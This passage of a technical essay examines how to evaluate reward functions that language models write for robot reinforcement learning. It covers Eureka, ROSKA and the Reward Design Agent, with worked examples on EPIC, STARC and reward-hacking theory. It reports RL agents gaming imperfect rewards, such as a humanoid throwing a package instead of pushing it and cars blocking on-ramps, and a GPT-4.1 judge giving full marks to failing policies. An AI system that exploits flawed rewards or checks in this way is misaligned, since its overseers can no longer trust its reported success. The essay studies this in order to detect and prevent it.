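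Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with several other models of that period, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder. For almost all of them, the average reward still did worse than the original with new seeds, while the best reward from the repeated searches beat it on four of five tasks. Only a combination of GPT-4.1 nano and mini produced a reward that beat the original on the humanoid. Much stronger models have appeared since and may well do better on average, and the same protocol could test this.

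### Dependence on the learning algorithm

New seeds do not test whether a reward works with a different algorithm or different settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a *learning context*. They define a reward r₁ as overfit to a context D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse in D₁ but better over a wider range of contexts D:

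M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where M is the average ground-truth performance of policies trained on that reward. For instance, r₁ might give a success rate of 90% with one learning rate and average 40% over six learning rates, while r₂ gives 80% and 70%.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid. Each reward assigns one number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on these rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, while varying the discount factor and the learning rate. They also compared three algorithms that use neural networks. Some rewards did well in one training setup and badly in another, and their rankings were largely uncorrelated across setups.

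Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the problem for robot tasks. Booth and colleagues measured performance over all of training, so a reward that led to slow learning scored badly even if the final policy was good. They also varied the discount factor from 0.99 down to 0.5. At 0.5, a reward six steps away is discounted to less than 2% of its value. The best policy for a given reward can change across such a wide range of discount factors, so some of the disagreement may come from the agents solving different problems.

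People overfit rewards too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of grid, and 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen. For 53%, the reward failed to encode the task, meaning that its optimal policy differed significantly from what the expert intended.

Eureka's experiments used the benchmarks' own PPO settings, which earlier researchers had tuned to make the human rewards work well. This put the generated rewards at a disadvantage, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this is why those rewards produced less smooth training curves. However, Eureka then searched through hundreds of candidates for a reward that worked with exactly those settings. Both rewards were therefore matched to the same settings, and the result does not show which would do better with another algorithm.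 Xie and colleagues also tuned their settings on the expert rewards and then kept them fixed, and Sun and colleagues reused those settings.

A crossed test would separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm and its settings. The evaluator trains policies with the generated reward and the human reward under the same four combinations of algorithm and settings, using five seeds for each reward in each combination. This requires 40 training runs, a tenth of what Eureka's searches may use on one task. If the generated reward leads to higher success rates under all four combinations, the advantage probably comes from the reward. If it does so only under the settings used in the search, the evaluator can recommend the reward only with those settings.

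### Rewards tested on a partly trained policy

The starting policy is also part of the context. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, criticise Eureka for training every policy from scratch, which they consider wasteful. Their system, ROSKA, continues from the best policy of the previous round after mixing its parameters with random ones:

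starting parameters = α × (best previous parameters) + (1 − α) × (random parameters)

The new policy starts with everything the old one learned when α = 1 and from scratch when α = 0. ROSKA tries several values of α in short training runs for each new reward, then continues with the most promising value.

Huang and colleagues report that ROSKA achieved an average normalised improvement of 95.3% with 89% of the data. This does not show that ROSKA writes better rewards than Eureka, because Eureka's 52% improvement was averaged over a different set of tasks and because a ROSKA score depends on both the reward and the starting policy. For example, a reward given only for pulling the drawer would be useless for an untrained arm, but it could work well for an arm already trained with an earlier reward to grip the handle.

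ROSKA also keeps generating new rewards until one beats the previous record. If two batches of the same size contained equally good rewards, tested from the same starting policy, the second would still have a 50% chance of beating the first. A rising record is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are improving. To test the final reward by itself, an evaluator would have to train new policies on it from random parameters, with seeds not used in the search. A low score in that test would not count against ROSKA's policy, since the user can keep the policy and discard the reward.

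## When a reward that scores well trains a failing policy

A generated reward can pass every fidelity test and still train a policy that never succeeds. Wang and colleagues point out that judging a reward by its trained policy mixes up the quality of the reward with that of the training. Either the agent never learned to collect the reward, or it learned to collect it in states where the reward is wrong. The success rate is zero in both cases, but the evaluator needs to know which happened, because longer training may fix a failure to learn but gives the agent more time to exploit a mistake in the reward.

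### A perfect reward that the agent cannot learn from

If the success indicator is the ground truth, using it as the reward gives perfect fidelity, with a correlation of 1 and an EPIC distance of 0. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained policies with the success indicator as the reward on 16 simulated tasks. In 12 ManiSkill tasks, a robot arm handles objects on a table. In 4 HumanoidBench tasks, a humanoid robot does things such as push a package to a target. Each policy trained for 50 million steps on ManiSkill or 10 million on HumanoidBench, with three seeds per task.

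The table compares the success indicator with three dense rewards. Like Eureka, the Reward Design Agent generates rewards as code, but it also uses a vision-language model to describe what went wrong in videos of the trained policies.

| Reward used in training | Success on ManiSkill | Success on HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|
| Success indicator | 17% | 0% |
| Human-designed dense reward | 74% | 5% |
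| Eureka | 87% | 52% |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 42% |

The 17% comes almost entirely from two tasks, pushing a cube and pulling a cube, in which every policy succeeded. Success rates on the other ten were between 0% and 1%. An untrained arm probably moves a cube into the target area by accident often enough to learn from it, but it won't plug in a charger that way. If random movement completes a task once in a billion steps, an agent that moves at random for 50 million steps has a 5% chance of receiving any reward.

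At least one of the dense rewards produced some success on each of the ten tasks, so none was beyond the learning algorithm. On the charger task, policies trained on the human-designed and Eureka rewards always failed, but those trained with the Reward Design Agent had a 67% success rate. But on a HumanoidBench task that involves opening a door and walking through it, policies trained on each of the four rewards scored 0%, so the cause could be the rewards, the algorithm or the short training.

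A dense reward can fail for the same reason if, like exp(−20d), it hardly changes where the agent starts.

### A nearly perfect reward with one bad state

The other cause is *reward hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance under the true one, and a single mistake in the reward can be enough to cause it.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, and the coverage distribution weights them equally. The true reward is 1 in each of 100 goal states and 0 elsewhere. The generated reward is identical except in one non-goal state, the "false state", where it is 2.

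| Quantity | True reward | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Mean of the squares | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| Standard deviation | 0.300 | 0.306 |

The mean product of the two rewards is 0.100, so the covariance is 0.100 − 0.100 × 0.102 = 0.0898. The correlation is 0.0898 / (0.300 × 0.306) = 0.98. Both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, so the correlation determines the EPIC distance, which is 0.10. The generated reward also ranks a random goal state above a random non-goal state 99.9% of the time.

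Suppose the agent can reach either a goal or the false state in one step and stay there. With γ = 0.99, staying at a goal earns a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 under both rewards. Staying in the false state earns 200 under the generated reward, so the optimal policy for that reward goes there and earns 0 under the true one. It would still go there if the false state were up to 68 steps further away than the nearest goal, assuming the agent collects no reward on the way.

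A different mistake can produce the same fidelity score and do no harm. If the generated reward has no false state but gives 0 in four of the 100 goal states, its correlation with the true reward is again 0.98, but the agent can go to one of the other 96 goals. An agent seeks out states where the reward is too high and avoids states where it is too low, so rewards that are too high are usually more dangerous. Neither the correlation nor the EPIC distance distinguishes between the two kinds of error.

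Mirage, the maze reward with a false peak behind a wall, is a published version of the same problem.

### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

In the 1,000-state example, the generated reward differs from the true one by an average of 0.002 per state. In their paper on STARC, Skalse and colleagues explain why such a small error offers little protection against a failing policy. Testing on a fixed dataset only checks the reward's accuracy on one distribution of data, and optimising the reward changes that distribution. They add that a small error can mislead even if the distribution stays the same. If the true reward is tiny everywhere, reversing its sign produces a tiny error but reverses the ranking of policies.

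Fluri, Lang and colleagues call the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch (*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, 2024). They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. An evaluator therefore can't use one threshold, such as an average error of 0.01, for every task, because how low the error must be depends on how often the data contain the states a bad policy would visit.

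### Why the regret bound does not rule this out

EPIC's proven bound on regret holds here, but it is too loose to rule out even a total failure, despite the small distance. The bound is proportional to K, which measures how much more often the two optimal policies use a transition than it appears in the coverage distribution. The policy that stays in the false state makes the same transition at every step, and the coverage distribution gives all transitions into that state a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. K is therefore at least 1,000.

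The table repeats the calculation for larger environments, always with 10% goal states and one false state.

| States | Correlation | EPIC distance | Smallest possible K | Regret bound with that K | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.978 | 0.104 | 1,000 | 53,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.9998 | 0.011 | 100,000 | 533,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.0033 | 1,000,000 | 1,690,000 | 100 |

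The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states, while K is proportional to the number of states. As states are added, the fidelity score therefore improves while the bound gets looser. In the smallest environment, the bound rules out a total loss only if the distance is below 0.0002. K can also be far larger than the table shows. Gleave and colleagues note that with uniform coverage of all transitions, it can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions.

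A better sample makes K small. Suppose half the transitions come from a policy that stays at a goal and half from the policy that stays in the false state. Then K is 2. The generated reward is 1 at the goal and 2 in the false state, so the correlation between the rewards is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1, its maximum. But the evaluator can collect this sample only after training.

STARC's guarantee contains a similar constant, U. If the agent can move to any state at any step, a STARC distance based on Euclidean length is 0.21 with 1,000 states and 0.0067 with a million. Regret equals the whole range of possible returns in both cases, so U must be at least 4.8 in the smaller environment and 150 in the larger one.

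### When optimising a reward can never do harm

An evaluator might hope to find imperfect rewards that are safe however hard the agent optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other can improve the generated reward's return while reducing the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

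Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as cleaning each room is all or nothing. It gives equal scores to some plans that the true reward scores differently, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

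This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. A plan that cleans the attic with probability one half, and cleans nothing else, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the two-room reward and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these plans in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. Expected return is the sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, a small change in the policy's probabilities can raise one and lower the other. So when the agent may use any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. This holds even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the generated reward. But for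 any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of behaviour, some imperfect but useful rewards are unhackable.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It makes no assumptions about how the agent searches for a policy, which limits its use in measurement because nearly every generated reward will count as hackable, including many that train excellent policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hacking occurred in 5 of 9 settings. They also suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns are close and weighting the remaining pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. An evaluator can approximate this weighting by comparing policies saved during training.

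### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. They call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive Pearson correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions of a chosen *base policy*. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

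One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with it in normal traffic. Policies trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so the cars already on the motorway drove faster while the others waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let the *gain* of a policy be its average reward per step minus that of the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. Then

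true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. To compute it, divide the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the base policy's, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. The theorem requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does.

The 1,000-state example shows how the formula works. Take a base policy that visits all the states equally often.

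| New policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the false state | 6.20 | 999 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Visits the 100 goals equally often | 2.94 | 9 | 2.37 | 3.00 |
| Stays at one goal | 2.94 | 999 | −3.67 | 3.00 |

The bound guarantees no improvement for the policy in the false state, despite its huge proxy gain, and this is almost exactly right. It also guarantees a good result for the policy that spreads its time over many goals, but it greatly underestimates the equally successful policy that stays at one goal. Many robot tasks resemble the last row. For example, a successful policy holds a drawer open in a position that the base policy hardly ever reached.

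The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the return during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. For four of them, the table gives the median true reward over five seeds. In the tomato task, the proxy rewards the robot for watering tomatoes and for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
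|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without the penalty, every trained policy did much worse than its base policy, although the proxy and true rewards were correlated on the base policy's behaviour. The penalty prevented this in all four environments, but in pandemic control it also prevented most of the possible improvement. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

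The main lesson for measurement is to report which policy produced the sample and how far the trained policy has moved from it. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the χ² divergence between the two policies by training a neural network to distinguish their states and actions. Comparing only the actions chosen in each state is not enough, because small differences can accumulate. In the insulin task, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

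What counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. It is sometimes too lenient. Suppose the base policy for the cabinet task moves at random and never opens the cabinet. A policy that holds the handle forever is no worse, so it does not count as hacking. The success indicator is also constant across the base policy's states, so the correlation is undefined. A partly successful policy, such as one trained on a human-designed reward, is a better base policy.

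### Diagnosing a failing policy

The evaluator can usually tell the two causes apart with four checks. The first two take little compute if the training run saved its policies.

1. *Plot the generated return and the success rate together.* Run each saved policy for the same number of episodes and record both quantities. If neither rises, the agent probably never learned. If the generated return rises while the success rate stays at zero or falls, the agent is collecting reward for something other than success.
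2. *Compute the generated return of a known success.* This can come from a person controlling the robot, a scripted movement, or a policy trained on another reward. Start from the same state and use the same discount factor. If the success has a higher return than the failing policy, the reward ranks the two correctly and the agent failed to find the better behaviour. If the failing policy has the higher return, the reward is wrong.
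3. *Measure fidelity again on the failing policy's own states.* List the states with the highest generated reward and check each against the ground truth.
4. *Train with a second algorithm.* Compare both the generated returns and the success rates of the two policies.

The table applies the first two checks to four invented training runs on the cabinet task, each with a different reward.

| Generated return during training | Success rate during training | Generated return of a known success | Likely cause |
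|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | Stays at 0% | 1 | The agent never found the reward |
| Rises to 10 | Stays at 0% | 1 | The reward pays more for failing |
| Rises to 10 | Stays at 0% | 40 | The agent got stuck on an intermediate reward |
| Rises to 60 | Rises to 70%, then falls to 5% | 40 | The agent found a mistake late in training |

The second row is the faulty reward for touching the handle from the first section. An evaluator can distinguish it from the third row only by scoring a known success. The last row shows why an evaluator needs the whole curve. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward first rises with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. An evaluator who reports only the best saved policy, as Eureka's final test does, would record 70% and miss the collapse.

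In the third check, the correlation is undefined if the policy never leaves the false state, because both rewards are then constant on the policy's states. The evaluator can pool these states with the original sample. In the 1,000-state example, drawing half the sample uniformly from all the states and half from the false state lowers the correlation from 0.98 to −0.01. It is simpler to report the average of each reward on the policy's own states, which here is 2 for the generated reward and 0 for the true one.

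In the fourth check, success with a second algorithm does not show that the reward is correct, because that algorithm may have been too weak to find the reward's mistake. Comparing the two policies' generated returns helps show whether the reward or the algorithm caused the failure. If the policy with the higher generated return also succeeds more often, the other algorithm probably failed to learn. If it succeeds less often, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order. This is an instance of hackability, and a stronger algorithm will probably make the result worse.

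### Two cases from a code-reward system

Lee and colleagues report that the Reward Design Agent failed on a HumanoidBench basketball task in which the robot has to catch a ball and then throw it into the basket. They found that the reward for catching consistently suppressed exploration of throwing. Policies trained on the system's reward never scored a basket, but GPT-4.1 gave them full marks when it graded videos of them against the written instruction. If the researchers had used this grade instead of the success indicator, they would have missed the failure.

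The published explanation implies that the agent got stuck on an intermediate reward, but the reported figures do not rule out a mistake in the reward itself. Policies trained on Eureka's reward succeeded in 33% of cases, and computing the Reward Design Agent's reward on those successful throws would show which explanation is right. If a throw has a higher return than holding the ball, the agent needs better exploration. If not, the reward for catching is too large.

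The other case is a training log from the package task. The humanoid pushed the box almost to its destination and stayed pressed against it. From step 312 of the 500-step episode onwards, the reward component for closeness to the goal was about 0.92 out of 1, but the success signal was zero at every step. The vision-language model's report suggests that the box was outside the 0.1-metre threshold or not placed precisely enough. That may be right, and a robot that receives a high reward at every step for staying near the target gains little by finishing. However, a similar term in the revised code is exp(−distance), and if the logged component used the same formula, 0.92 would correspond to about 0.08 metres, which is inside the threshold. The evaluator should print the distance that the success test uses before attributing the failure to the reward or the training.

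The same checks work for embedding rewards, such as those from the three smaller CLIP models, whose policies never knelt. Using each model to score pictures of a kneeling robot and pictures of the robot under the policy it trained would show whether kneeling had the higher reward. If it did, the training caused the failure, and a different algorithm or a better starting position might fix it.

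## When a policy succeeds on a reward that disagrees with the standard

A generated reward can also fail a fidelity test and still train a policy that succeeds. Eureka's cabinet reward had a negative correlation, yet its policy scored very high. Sometimes the disagreement is harmless. In other cases the policy passes the success test while ignoring part of what the user asked for, which the success rate doesn't reflect.

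### Different values, same best action

Suppose an agent chooses one of five actions and the task then ends.

| Action | True value | Generated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 4 |

Both columns have a mean of 3. The products of the paired deviations are 4, −2, 0, 0 and −2, which sum to zero, so the correlation is 0 and the EPIC distance is 0.71, the same as for an unrelated reward. But A is the best action in both columns, so an agent that tries every action and keeps the one with the highest generated value still picks the best action under the standard.

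The disagreement is harmless when every policy that is optimal for the generated reward is also optimal for the true one. Sharing one optimal policy isn't enough. If E also had a generated value of 5, A would still be optimal under both rewards, but the agent might learn E instead. A constant reward shares an optimal policy with every other reward, yet the agent can't learn anything from it because it makes all policies equally good.

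The agent must also reach the optimum. An agent that starts at C and moves to a neighbouring action whenever that raises the generated value will go to D and then stop at E, which has the lowest true value. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in any environment, but the rewards in this table agree on the best action only because of which actions are available.

An evaluator can rarely list every policy for a robot, but can check whether the saved policies with the highest returns under the generated reward also have the highest success rates. Disagreement among poor policies matters less, as long as training doesn't get stuck on them.

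### A poor human reward as the reference

A low correlation with a human-designed reward may be due to flaws in the human reward. Ma and colleagues proposed this to explain why Eureka's correlations fell on harder tasks. In their appendix, they treat that trend as validating the hypothesis, but the hypothesis needs evidence other than the trend it was meant to explain.

The kettle task supplies some. The policy trained on the human-designed reward had a success rate of 0.11, and one round of revision by Eureka raised it to 0.91. The printed code contains a likely reason. For each hand, the program adds up the distances from the five fingertips to the handle. When both sums are below 0.7, it adds

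0.5 − 2 × (distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle)

to the reward, and otherwise it adds nothing. The added term is negative whenever the spout is more than 0.25 from the bucket. At a distance of 0.5, for example, completing the grip costs the agent 0.5.

The training log fits this explanation. The right hand's sum averaged about 0.4 after the start of training, but the left hand's stayed between 0.69 and 1.02 at the later checkpoints, mostly just outside the limit. A better reward would have to disagree with the human reward near the grip. But this is only one task, and not one of the nine for which Ma and colleagues computed correlations. The success test also doesn't check whether any water leaves the kettle, so 0.91 may overstate how often the robot pours.

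Scoring a known success with the human reward, as one would to diagnose a failing policy, would test the hypothesis more directly. If Eureka's policy succeeds more often than the policy trained on the human reward but has a lower return under that reward, the human reward ranks the worse policy higher. If Eureka's policy has the higher return, the problem was in the training. Ma and colleagues already computed the human reward on transitions from Eureka's training runs, so this comparison would need little extra work.

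Explaining the trend also requires a measure of each human reward's quality that does not depend on Eureka. An evaluator could search for better weights for the terms in each human reward and record how much the success rate improves. If the hypothesis is right, the improvement should be largest on the tasks with the lowest correlations. Several experts could also write rewards for the same task independently. If their rewards correlated weakly with one another but worked equally well, the low correlations would reflect the variety of possible designs rather than poor design.

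### Success without following the instruction

Disagreement is harmful when the policy succeeds only because the success indicator leaves out part of the instruction. Lee and colleagues measured this in their Reward Design Agent study, on the same 12 ManiSkill and 4 HumanoidBench tasks they used to test the sparse reward.

In the package task, the instruction tells a humanoid to walk to a box, place both hands behind it and push it smoothly to a target while keeping its balance. The success test checks only whether the box is within 0.1 metres of the target horizontally, so hands, speed and height do not count. The episode ends as soon as the test passes, so a box flying over the target could count as delivered before it landed.

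Lee and colleagues gave Eureka and their own system the same language model (GPT-5), instructions, training settings and computing budget. Each search ran for five rounds, with four candidate rewards per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench, and each task had three random seeds. The systems differed mainly in their feedback. Eureka received statistics for each reward component and the success rate. The Reward Design Agent worked from videos as well:

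1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with a component for each subtask.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records three attempts.
3. GPT-5 looks at images and reward values from each attempt and grades every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation.
4. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average grade.
5. GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the reward code to correct the faults it described.

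A separate model, GPT-4.1, then graded videos of the trained policies against the full instruction. Lee and colleagues call the resulting 0-to-1 score the *alignment rate*. The table gives success first and alignment second.

| Task | Eureka | Reward Design Agent | Human-designed dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| Deliver a package | 0.95 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
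| Open a door and go through | 0.00 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Basketball | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| HumanoidBench average | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| ManiSkill average | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.68 |

The study's text reports 0.08 success and 0.25 alignment for human-designed rewards on HumanoidBench, but its main figure shows 0.05 and 0.16. The table uses the figure's values because they match the averages of the results for the four tasks.

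The harm is clearest in the package row, where Eureka's humanoid threw the box to the target instead of pushing it as instructed, and still succeeded in 95% of cases. The success rates alone show almost no difference between the two systems.

The Reward Design Agent's own search had the same problem at first. An early policy for this task had a success rate of 1.0 but an alignment of only 0.30, because the humanoid leaned its torso against the box. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. A humanoid pushing with its torso alone would then receive almost no reward for that movement. Alignment rose to 0.68 by the end of the search. The success rate could not have guided these later revisions because it had already reached its maximum.

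The small gap on ManiSkill came from two tasks. When the task was to stand a peg upright, Eureka's policies always succeeded but had an alignment of 0.46, compared with 1.00 for the Reward Design Agent. On the charger task, Eureka's policies failed outright. Over the other ten tasks, Eureka's average alignment was slightly higher than the Reward Design Agent's, at 0.96 compared with 0.94.

Lee and colleagues attribute the small gap to the ManiSkill tasks being short enough that numerical feedback may suffice, but the instructions could also explain it. ManiSkill comes with its own task descriptions, and the one for the charger only requires the robot to pick it up and insert it. HumanoidBench has no written descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and their package instruction includes details about how to push. A policy that succeeds can hardly violate an instruction that specifies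 only the result. Adding requirements such as "without dragging it across the table" to the ManiSkill instructions would show which explanation is right.

### How far to trust the alignment score

GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy four times each, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). With three seeds, that makes 60 ratings per task, but they cover only 15 videos from three policies. Repeating the ratings reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency but doesn't help predict how a fourth training run would turn out.

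The printed scores also don't match the published calculation. Lee and colleagues say they divided the mean rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet several scores are lower and some are 0. They probably subtracted 1 from the rating and divided by 4. All 64 scores for individual tasks also match multiples of 1/24 after rounding, whereas averaging 60 ratings would normally produce other values as well. Taking the median rating for each policy and then averaging over three seeds would produce this pattern, and so would using only six ratings per task. Computing the scores' uncertainty requires knowing which method they used.

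The rating also combines the result with how the policy acted. The instructions to GPT-4.1 mention goal completion, correct actions and the order of steps, and they reserve ratings of 4 and 5 for attempts that achieve the goal. An attempt that throws the box to its destination and one that pushes it carefully but stops short might both receive a 3. Separate grades for result and manner would distinguish them.

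The judge did not always apply its own scale. If the success test is right, the basketball policies that received full marks without scoring a basket should have been rated at most 3, or 0.50. That correction alone would lower the system's HumanoidBench average from 0.70 to 0.57 and reduce its lead over Eureka from 0.23 to 0.10. The judge also gave full marks to policies that succeeded only 67% of the time on the charger task. Success on that task requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its final position, which is hard to see in a video.

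The way each system selects rewards also complicates the comparison. The Reward Design Agent kept the rewards whose policies GPT-5 graded most highly on video, while Eureka's method keeps those with the highest task fitness. On HumanoidBench, each system then led on the kind of measure it had used for selection. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the final judge to reduce bias towards GPT-5's own work. But both models come from OpenAI and grade images against text, so they may wrongly approve the same policies for the same reasons.

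The difference in success is no more reliable. Eureka's 0.33 on basketball probably means that one of three seeds learned to score. If that seed had failed, Eureka's HumanoidBench average would have been 0.44, almost the same as the Reward Design Agent's 0.42.

Another experiment suggests that the visual feedback does more than improve a judge's assessment. Lee and colleagues added parts of their system to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over the charger and package tasks.

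| System | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Continuing from the best earlier policy | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Adding analysis of videos | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Full Reward Design Agent | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Adding the video analysis raised both success and alignment. No vision-language model judges success. However, the final success rate of 1.00 doesn't match the separate results for the two tasks, 0.67 and 1.00. The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain came from better feedback to the language model or from choosing candidates differently.

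A fairer comparison would run both systems with both selection measures and have people grade the videos without knowing which system produced them. The simulator's own test could also cover much of the package instruction by requiring both hands to touch the box during most of the push and the box to stay on the floor. Eureka could then select for these requirements too, and any remaining gap between the systems would be better evidence that visual feedback helps.

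### A preference that the instruction did not mention

In Eureka's study of a running humanoid, 20 students who had not worked on the project watched videos of two policies in random order, and a large majority preferred the slower one. Ma and colleagues had trained that policy using human feedback written in everyday language instead of the automatic training summary, with Eureka generating one reward per round instead of 16. They describe its gait as safer and more stable.

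In the package task, the success test did not check part of the instruction. In the running task, the test matched the instruction, but neither the test nor the instruction included the stable gait that viewers wanted. A judge that grades videos strictly against the instruction, as GPT-4.1 did, might have preferred the faster humanoid.

The study is also narrow, because all 20 viewers compared the same two policies. Their answers are good evidence about that pair, but not about how often written feedback leads to a policy that people prefer. Repeating the procedure with several people giving comments and several seeds for each reward would answer that question.

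### Judging a reward only by its policy

People disagree about whether evaluators should judge a reward only by how well the resulting policy performs. The formal definition that Ma and colleagues use favours doing so, because it measures a reward only by the fitness of the trained policy. Lee and colleagues define the best reward in the same way, except that their score measures how well the policy follows the instruction.

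Accepting such a reward because its policy succeeds makes sense for a user who will run the policy and discard the reward. A reward that measures success accurately can still train a policy poorly, as the sparse success indicator does. In Singh and colleagues' hungry-and-thirsty grid, an evaluator who rejected rewards for disagreeing with the fitness function would have rejected the best ones.

Supporters of this view can also answer the example of the thrown package by saying that the success test is at fault and that the remedy is a better way to score the policy. Measuring the reward's fidelity against the same test would not have helped, because a reward that gives full credit for a thrown box agrees with the test perfectly. The alignment rate, though flawed, is itself a policy outcome.

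The opposing argument is that testing a policy shows only what it does in the situations tested. If 100 test attempts contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Examining the reward function can show what behavior it rewards in other situations. Before any policy has learned to throw, someone reading the package reward could check whether a throw would score as high as a push.

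A success rate also depends jointly on the reward, environment, learning algorithm and amount of training. Both definitions hold the environment and algorithm fixed, so they support the claim that a reward trained a good policy with that environment and algorithm. Papers often make the broader claim that a system writes good rewards.

The two sides mostly disagree about what happens after the test. The outcome is enough for a finished policy that will stay in the environment where the evaluator tested it, provided the score covers the whole instruction and the test includes enough attempts. A low correlation is then a reason to look at the policy's behaviour, but not to reject the policy. One policy's success is not enough if someone will train on the reward again.

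### Using the reward again

*New dynamics* can turn a harmless disagreement into a harmful one. In the five-action example, suppose a change to the robot makes action A impossible. The generated reward is then highest for E, which has the lowest true value, and the correlation between the two rewards on the four remaining actions is −1. One could have anticipated this risk from the original correlation of 0, but not from the success rate measured before the change.

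The box in the package task is a cube 0.8 metres wide with a mass of only about 2.6 kilograms, according to the constants in the environment's code. A humanoid can throw a box that light but might not be able to throw one ten times as heavy, in which case Eureka's finished policy would probably fail. A new policy trained on the same reward might learn to push the heavier box, or it might never move it. We can't tell which from the original success rate of 0.95.

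A reward can sometimes be reused successfully. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to write a reward for turning a pen to random orientations in a simulated hand, and trained a policy on it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward but a fixed sequence of target orientations that made up a pen-spinning trick. The policy learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained from scratch on the same reward and sequence did not complete a single cycle, so the reuse depended on the earlier policy as well as the reward. The simulator's physics stayed the same, so this tested the reward with new goals and a new starting policy, but not with new dynamics.

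A stronger optimiser can help or harm. In the five-action example, it would help an agent that had stopped at E find A. In other cases, a weak optimiser succeeds at the task because it fails to find the behaviour with the highest reward, and a stronger one could find that behaviour and fail the task.

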